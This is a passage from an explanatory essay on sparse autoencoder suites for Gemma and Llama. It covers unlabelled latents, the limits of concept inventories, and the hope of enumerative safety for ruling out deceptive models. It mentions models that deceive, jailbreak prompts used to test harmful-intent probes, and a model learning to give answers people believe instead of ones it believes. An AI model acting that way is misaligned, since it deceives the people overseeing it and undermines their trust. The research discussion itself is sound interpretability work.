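For the other latent, the label "Coding snippets and equations" ranked only slightly above one about medical research, and the agent concluded that the latent responds to several things. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that when the original label still ranked highest, the latent was typically poorly defined or had several meanings. The agent can identify this problem but can't fix it with a better label.

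### How many diffuse latents would better labels remove?

None of the studies that tested better labels on Gemma 2 SAEs counted the latents with poor labels that they recovered. A rough estimate is possible from the scores that Paulo and colleagues published for a 131K-wide SAE on Gemma 2 9B. They compared labels based on the strongest firings with labels based on all ten bands of firing strength. If the scores approximately follow a bell curve, the following shares of latents fall below a pass mark of 0.65:

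| Labels based on | Fail fuzzing | Fail detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings | 28% | 32% |
| All ten bands | 18% | 28% |

Most of these failures are probably diffuse latents, because the tests leave out latents that fire too rarely and fewer than 0.1% of latents in SAEs of this kind are dense. Some of the other failures may be latents that track position.

Better examples thus remove about a third of the failures on fuzzing but only about an eighth on detection, probably because they help the labelling model name the right words more than the right contexts. Showing more examples doesn't seem to help much. The median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.76 with 40, then fell to 0.75 with 60.

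Choosing the better of two labels for each latent would probably remove more failures. The whole-range label was far better for the "buffer" latent, while the label based on the strongest firings was far better for the food latent. Researchers would have to choose the label on one set of texts and score it on another, because the best of several labels can score well by chance.

With the labelling methods tested so far, roughly 18 to 28% of the latents that fire often enough to test would still fall below this pass mark. Since labels written by people score no better, many of these latents probably follow no simple pattern in short passages. Some could have usable labels that describe their effects, especially in the later layers.

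## Can a suite with unlabelled latents count as an inventory of a model's concepts?

Neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope gives a complete inventory of its model's concepts, and the unlabelled latents are only one reason. Even if every latent had an accurate label, some concepts would have no latent, and a second SAE for the same layer would give a different list. A suite can still provide good evidence that a model represents a concept, but it provides much weaker evidence that a model lacks one, which is what researchers originally hoped to show.

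### Why researchers wanted a complete list

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, looked for a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Ordinary testing can't provide this because, as Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams*, machine learning normally deals with average performance over a range of inputs, while "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. With a complete set of the model's concepts, researchers might be able to check each concept instead of every possible input. Researchers call this plan enumerative safety, and Olah describes it as vague and highly speculative.

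A search for deception alone would not be enough. Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model needs some concept of lying to follow a detective story, for example. They therefore suggest a narrower check, in which concepts related to deception must play no part in certain circuits, the networks of connected concepts that carry out particular tasks. If $F$ is the set of all the model's concepts, the check is:

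$$\text{for every } f \in F:\quad f \text{ concerns deception} \;\Rightarrow\; f \text{ plays no part in circuits } X, Y, Z$$

Researchers using a suite can apply this check only to latents with usable labels. Even if the statement holds for all of them, a single overlooked concept could make it false for the model.

The number of states a model can be in grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, saw no way to search or enumerate these states unless the states separate into independent components that people can understand one at a time.

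The teams behind the two suites claimed much less than a complete inventory. Lieberum and colleagues call Gemma Scope comprehensive in the sense that it covers every layer and sublayer. They list preventing deception among the applications SAEs could help with if the approach succeeds, but they call SAEs an immature technique and note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Researchers at the time commonly used "features" for both latents and concepts, so OpenMOSS's subtitle for the Llama Scope paper, *Extracting Millions of Features from Llama-3.1-8B with Sparse Autoencoders*, doesn't necessarily claim millions of concepts.

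In March 2025, Smith and colleagues, several of whom had built Gemma Scope, wrote that current SAEs are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and doubted that such a set exists. The strong claim that a suite is an inventory of a model's concepts now appears mainly in how people describe the suites, as when Neuronpedia calls a latent a "thing that the model knows".

That version combines four claims, and unlabelled latents affect them to different degrees:

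| Claim | What it says | Effect of the unlabelled residue |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Every latent stands for a concept | Strong, although a latent without a label may still have a meaning |
| Coverage | Every concept has a latent | Slight, because a missing concept leaves no latent to label |
| Computation | The labelled latents account for what the model computes | Strong, because a few unlabelled latents can be active on most tokens |
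| Uniqueness | No other list would be equally correct | Slight, because a fully labelled list could still be one of many |

### A good label doesn't prove that the model uses a concept

Some latents that fail labelling tests probably have a meaning the tests missed, as the latents for first letters and for confidence do. Conversely, a latent can have an accurate label without representing anything the model has learned, which is also a problem for the claim that every latent has a meaning.

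In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with random weights. The resulting latents had interpretability scores similar to those of latents from trained models. Paulo and colleagues tested a different case, an SAE with random weights on a trained language model.

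A model with random weights can produce describable latents because its activations still depend on the text. The word "Tuesday" gives the model the same input vector every time, and random layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on "Tuesday", and the label "the word 'Tuesday'" will score well, although the model has learned nothing about days.

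The forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarises the reaction of several interpretability researchers, who considered the results valid but thought that the labelling procedure explained part of them. A procedure that shows short passages and rewards labels for single words gives high scores to latents like the one for "Tuesday". It is also useful for trained models to represent patterns in text, so the results don't establish that their latents are meaningless. But because a high score can't distinguish a pattern in the text from a concept in the model, the suite's latents would not be shown to be meaningful even if better labels covered all of them.

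Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the latents are an inventory of a model's concepts. In *stefanhex's shortform*, forum user stefanhex asks whether SAEs compress activations well because the activations consist of sparse concepts or only because texts fall into clusters. If clusters are the whole explanation, another clustering method should do about as well. The underlying difficulty, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is that no one has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with.

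Experiments that change the model provide better evidence than label scores. When Paulo and colleagues amplified one latent, Gemma 2 9B began to write about reputation, a result that depended on what the trained model does with that direction. A latent from a random model would probably fail such a test, because the model's output would be gibberish with or without the change. But only a small share of the latents in either suite have been tested this way.

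### Some concepts have no latent

Elhage and colleagues use themselves as examples of concepts that are easy to miss. Language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several members of the team, even though such people presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports such gaps in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but even the SAE with 34 million latents had identifiable latents for only about 60% of them. The model may still represent the others by combining latents for London and for a particular area. For several kinds of concept, a latent was more likely than not to exist only if the concept appeared at least about once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of live latents.

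If the same rule held for Gemma Scope, a 16K-wide SAE would usually have latents for concepts that appear at least once in 16,000 tokens, and a 1M-wide one for concepts that appear at least once in a million. These figures are only rough, because the rule comes from a different model and SAEs trained differently. The amount of training text is another limit, since a concept that appears once per billion tokens would have appeared only about four times in the 4 billion tokens used for each 16K-wide SAE.

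The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, contains what the latents fail to capture. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text on SAEs, points out that an SAE always loses some information because training pushes it to use few latents. Without that pressure, it could learn to copy the activation almost unchanged, without explaining anything.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in Gemma Scope SAEs in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the original activation to predict the error with a linear function:

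$$e = Ax + b + r$$

Here $A$ and $b$ are fitted to the data and $r$ is what the function can't predict. The function predicted about half of the error, so the error is not purely random noise. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer concepts that the SAE had yet to learn, which suggests that the predictable part contains more. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so widening an SAE is unlikely to remove all of the error.

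An SAE's error can be predictable even when no concept is missing. If an SAE had a latent for every concept but reconstructed every activation $x$ at 90% of its size, the error would be exactly $0.1x$, and a linear function of $x$ could predict all of it.

Smith and colleagues tested one important concept, harmful intent, at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to recognise harmful requests. To check whether the classifiers had only learned quirks of those prompts, they also tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training).

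A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation, was almost perfect even on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

In an exchange copied beneath the post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks disagreed that such classifiers test whether SAEs give a complete decomposition. Even if an SAE divided the activations perfectly into understandable latents, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not do much better on new prompts than an ordinary probe. That would depend on how well a small set of concepts predicts harmful intent.

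Marks's objection doesn't apply to another of the team's results. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, and it did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. If the SAE reconstructed the activations perfectly, the two probes would be the same, so the reconstruction must have lost some information that helps to recognise harmful intent.

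Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent for the SAE to learn. Olah gives the example of an image model with detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes. A linear probe can combine these to recognise dog heads in a layer where the model has not yet done so. Harmful intent could likewise be a mixture of simpler concepts, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. A commenter on the post suggested that the SAE may have learned the model's own concept, and that this concept differs slightly from the definition used in the datasets. The commenter proposed using latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

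Concepts may also have a shape that no single latent can match. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes concepts that a model represents as curved surfaces or lines. A latent has a fixed direction and covers only part of a curve. If a model arranged the months in a circle, several latents might each respond to part of the year, and a reader would see a few odd groups of months instead of one concept. The suite could then contain all the information about the concept without having a latent for the concept itself.

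### Labelled latents leave gaps in the computation

Lieberum and colleagues tested how much an SAE's errors matter to the model by replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Predictions consistently worsened more with residual-stream SAEs than with SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although all three types missed about the same share of the variation in the activations. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because every later layer depends on the residual stream, while a single sublayer adds only a small part of it. An SAE with low reconstruction error can therefore still make the model's predictions much worse.

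These tests used every latent, with or without a usable label. The labelled ones alone would probably do much worse, because some dense latents represent signals the model relies on. For example, removing the 24 directions that Deng and colleagues linked to most dense latents made the model's predictions far worse. A list without these directions could include many subjects and still fail to explain how the model works.

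Circuits make the problem worse because a single unlabelled latent can interrupt an explanation. Suppose that a latent for questions about fraud activates an unlabelled latent, which in turn activates one for refusals. A researcher can see that the first affects the last but doesn't know what the model represents in between. If each latent has an 80% chance of a usable label and a circuit passes through ten latents, the chance that all ten have one is

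$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

assuming that the labels succeed or fail independently. The check proposed by Elhage and colleagues concerns the part that concepts play in circuits, so it would run into these gaps constantly.

Some latents also fail the condition that people can understand each component by itself. The pair that adjusts Gemma 2 2B's confidence changes the effect of everything else in the residual stream. What a latent in a context-binding pair refers to seems to depend on the text. Separate entries for these latents would not fully explain what they do.

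### Different SAEs give different lists

Even if an SAE reconstructed every activation exactly and every latent had an accurate label, another SAE could divide the same activations into different latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting values than ReLU SAEs did, which is a reason for caution with Llama Scope, since OpenMOSS trained it with TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues found much higher overlap among their GPT-2 SAEs, so the overlap varies greatly with the model and the SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide the activations, not as a universal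 list of what the model uses.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different widths in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some latents added information that the smaller SAE lacked, so its inventory was incomplete. Others carried much the same information as latents it already had.

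They also trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE, to see whether its latents consisted of simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. It is therefore not obvious how long the inventory should be. A narrow SAE might represent Einstein with three general latents and a wide one with a separate latent for him, and both sets of labels could be accurate.

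Differences between SAEs' lists of latents matter less if researchers want to know what information the activations contain, because two different lists can cover the same information. They matter more when a search for a concept finds nothing. One SAE might have a general latent for deception while another divides the concept among fraud, bluffing in card games and lies in fiction. If a researcher searched the second SAE's labels for a general concept of deception and found none, the result would reflect how that SAE happened to divide the activations, which better labels would not change.

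### Is the residue only machinery?

A defender of the inventory could reply that the unlabelled latents mostly handle tasks such as tracking position, choosing a first letter and controlling the model's confidence. A model has to do these things to predict text, but an inventory of concepts doesn't need entries for them. Several of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues explained handle tasks of this kind.

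But Sun and colleagues tested for particular functions, so they could explain only the latents that have those functions. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained and may be quite different. Smith and colleagues, who developed a penalty to remove dense latents, thought some might be harmful by-products of training and others legitimate. If so, researchers should not treat them all alike.

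Besides supporting the model's internal computation, the dense directions that Deng and colleagues found carry information about a text's topic, and most people would expect an inventory of concepts to include topics.

The argument is even weaker for latents that aren't dense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues revived a silent latent that turned out to concern games, and the reputation latent at layer 32 had a label that poorly described when it fires. Both seem to represent ordinary subjects. If each latent counts once, near-dead and diffuse latents probably make up most of those without usable labels, so excluding the dense ones would still leave most of the group.

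Machinery can matter for safety too. Finding out whether a model hides its uncertainty, for example, would require understanding the latents that regulate its confidence. A list of the subjects a model knows about can reasonably leave machinery out, but enumerative safety requires a list of everything that could affect the model's behaviour.

### Could a dangerous concept go unlabelled?

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a full list of concepts would reveal "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to look for. Unlabelled latents are an obvious place for such problems to remain hidden. Labelling depends on a model recognising a theme and putting it in a short phrase. If a language model had a concept with no human equivalent, the texts that activate it might seem unrelated, and the latent would look diffuse.

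A simple calculation shows how much a search of the labels can establish. Suppose that researchers initially think there is a probability $p$ that a model has a certain concept. Let $c$ be the chance that the concept has a latent if the model has it, and $u$ the chance that this latent has a usable label. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1 - cu)}{1 - p\,cu}$$

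The table uses the invented values $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$:

| Chance that the latent has a usable label | Probability of the concept after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 20% | 46% |

With usable labels on three quarters of the latents, a failed search lowers the probability from 50% to 29%. Labelling the rest would lower it further, to 17%, but labels can't help if the concept has no latent. In the last row, the concept is hard for the labelling model to recognise, so the search provides almost no information. The calculation assumes one latent per concept. If several latents represented parts of the concept, a search would have more chances to find at least one.

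Concepts that matter for safety may also be rare in the text used to train and label the SAEs. The first Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without answers written by the model. Smith and colleagues suspected that these SAEs had therefore missed concepts specific to chats, and their classifiers for harmful intent improved after they fine-tuned the SAEs on real chats. Similarly, a concept that a model uses mainly when working as an agent could have no latent, or one that almost never fires in Neuronpedia's sample.

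Researchers can't tell from the labels whether the unlabelled latents in either suite include a dangerous concept. This isn't evidence that they do, and many of them may be mixtures produced by training.

### What an incomplete list is good for

Interpretability may not need a complete list of a model's concepts. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers could investigate a strange failure or detect deception with only an approximate picture of the model. They argue that if SAEs will eventually help with such ambitious tasks, SAEs should already let people do something new. This is why they ran the experiment on harmful intent, in which a simple linear probe did better than the SAEs.

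Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, said in the exchange that this experiment was only part of the reason the team lost confidence. Several other applications had also failed, and SAEs had shown problems such as absorption and missing concepts. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He thought that if SAEs had found a complete and clear decomposition, they should have done better.

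Marks replied that some of these failures counted against interpretability in general, because if an ordinary classifier solves a task, nobody needs to understand the model's concepts for that task, however good the SAE is. Marks agreed that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had never expected an exhaustive account and thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should already be useful.

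Another participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can give a quick first impression of a dataset but often draw boundaries in odd places. On this view, a latent suggests a hypothesis, which researchers then test by other means. Unlabelled latents leave researchers with fewer hypotheses but don't undermine the ones that pass a test. Smith and colleagues had one success of this kind when their SAE classifiers revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant details, such as whether they ended in brackets.

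But simpler methods can often do the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs initially looked promising for detecting misleading correlations and poor datasets, but that baselines without SAEs achieved similar results. Their findings don't rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that the positive and negative results are about different tasks. In their view, SAEs may be a poor choice when researchers want to detect or change a concept they already know, but a powerful one for discovering concepts they didn't know to look for. This fits the result on harmful intent, where the concept was known and labelled examples were available. But the distinction offers little reassurance about the unlabelled latents, because people who make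 discoveries by reading labels find concepts that are easy to describe, even if unexpected.

Marks estimated that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability, and expects more to come from cases where researchers know what worries them but lack data that isolates it. For example, a model might learn to give the answer a person believes is correct instead of the one the model believes is correct. Both behaviors produce the same output whenever the person is right, so those examples can't show which one the model has learned. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind asked whether this problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into better data as into interpretability.

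Marks's main example is SHIFT, a method tested on a classifier that was supposed to predict people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. Researchers read descriptions of the latents the classifier depended on and removed those related to gender, without needing examples that broke the link between gender and profession. Marks later accepted that the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text works about as well on this task, but still thinks SHIFT's approach could help in harder cases where no list of words would be enough.

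SHIFT needs descriptions only for the latents that one classifier uses, far fewer than an inventory would need. But if one of those latents carried information about gender and had no usable label, people would probably leave it in place. A test on biographies in which gender and profession are uncorrelated would reveal the mistake, but SHIFT is meant to work without such data.
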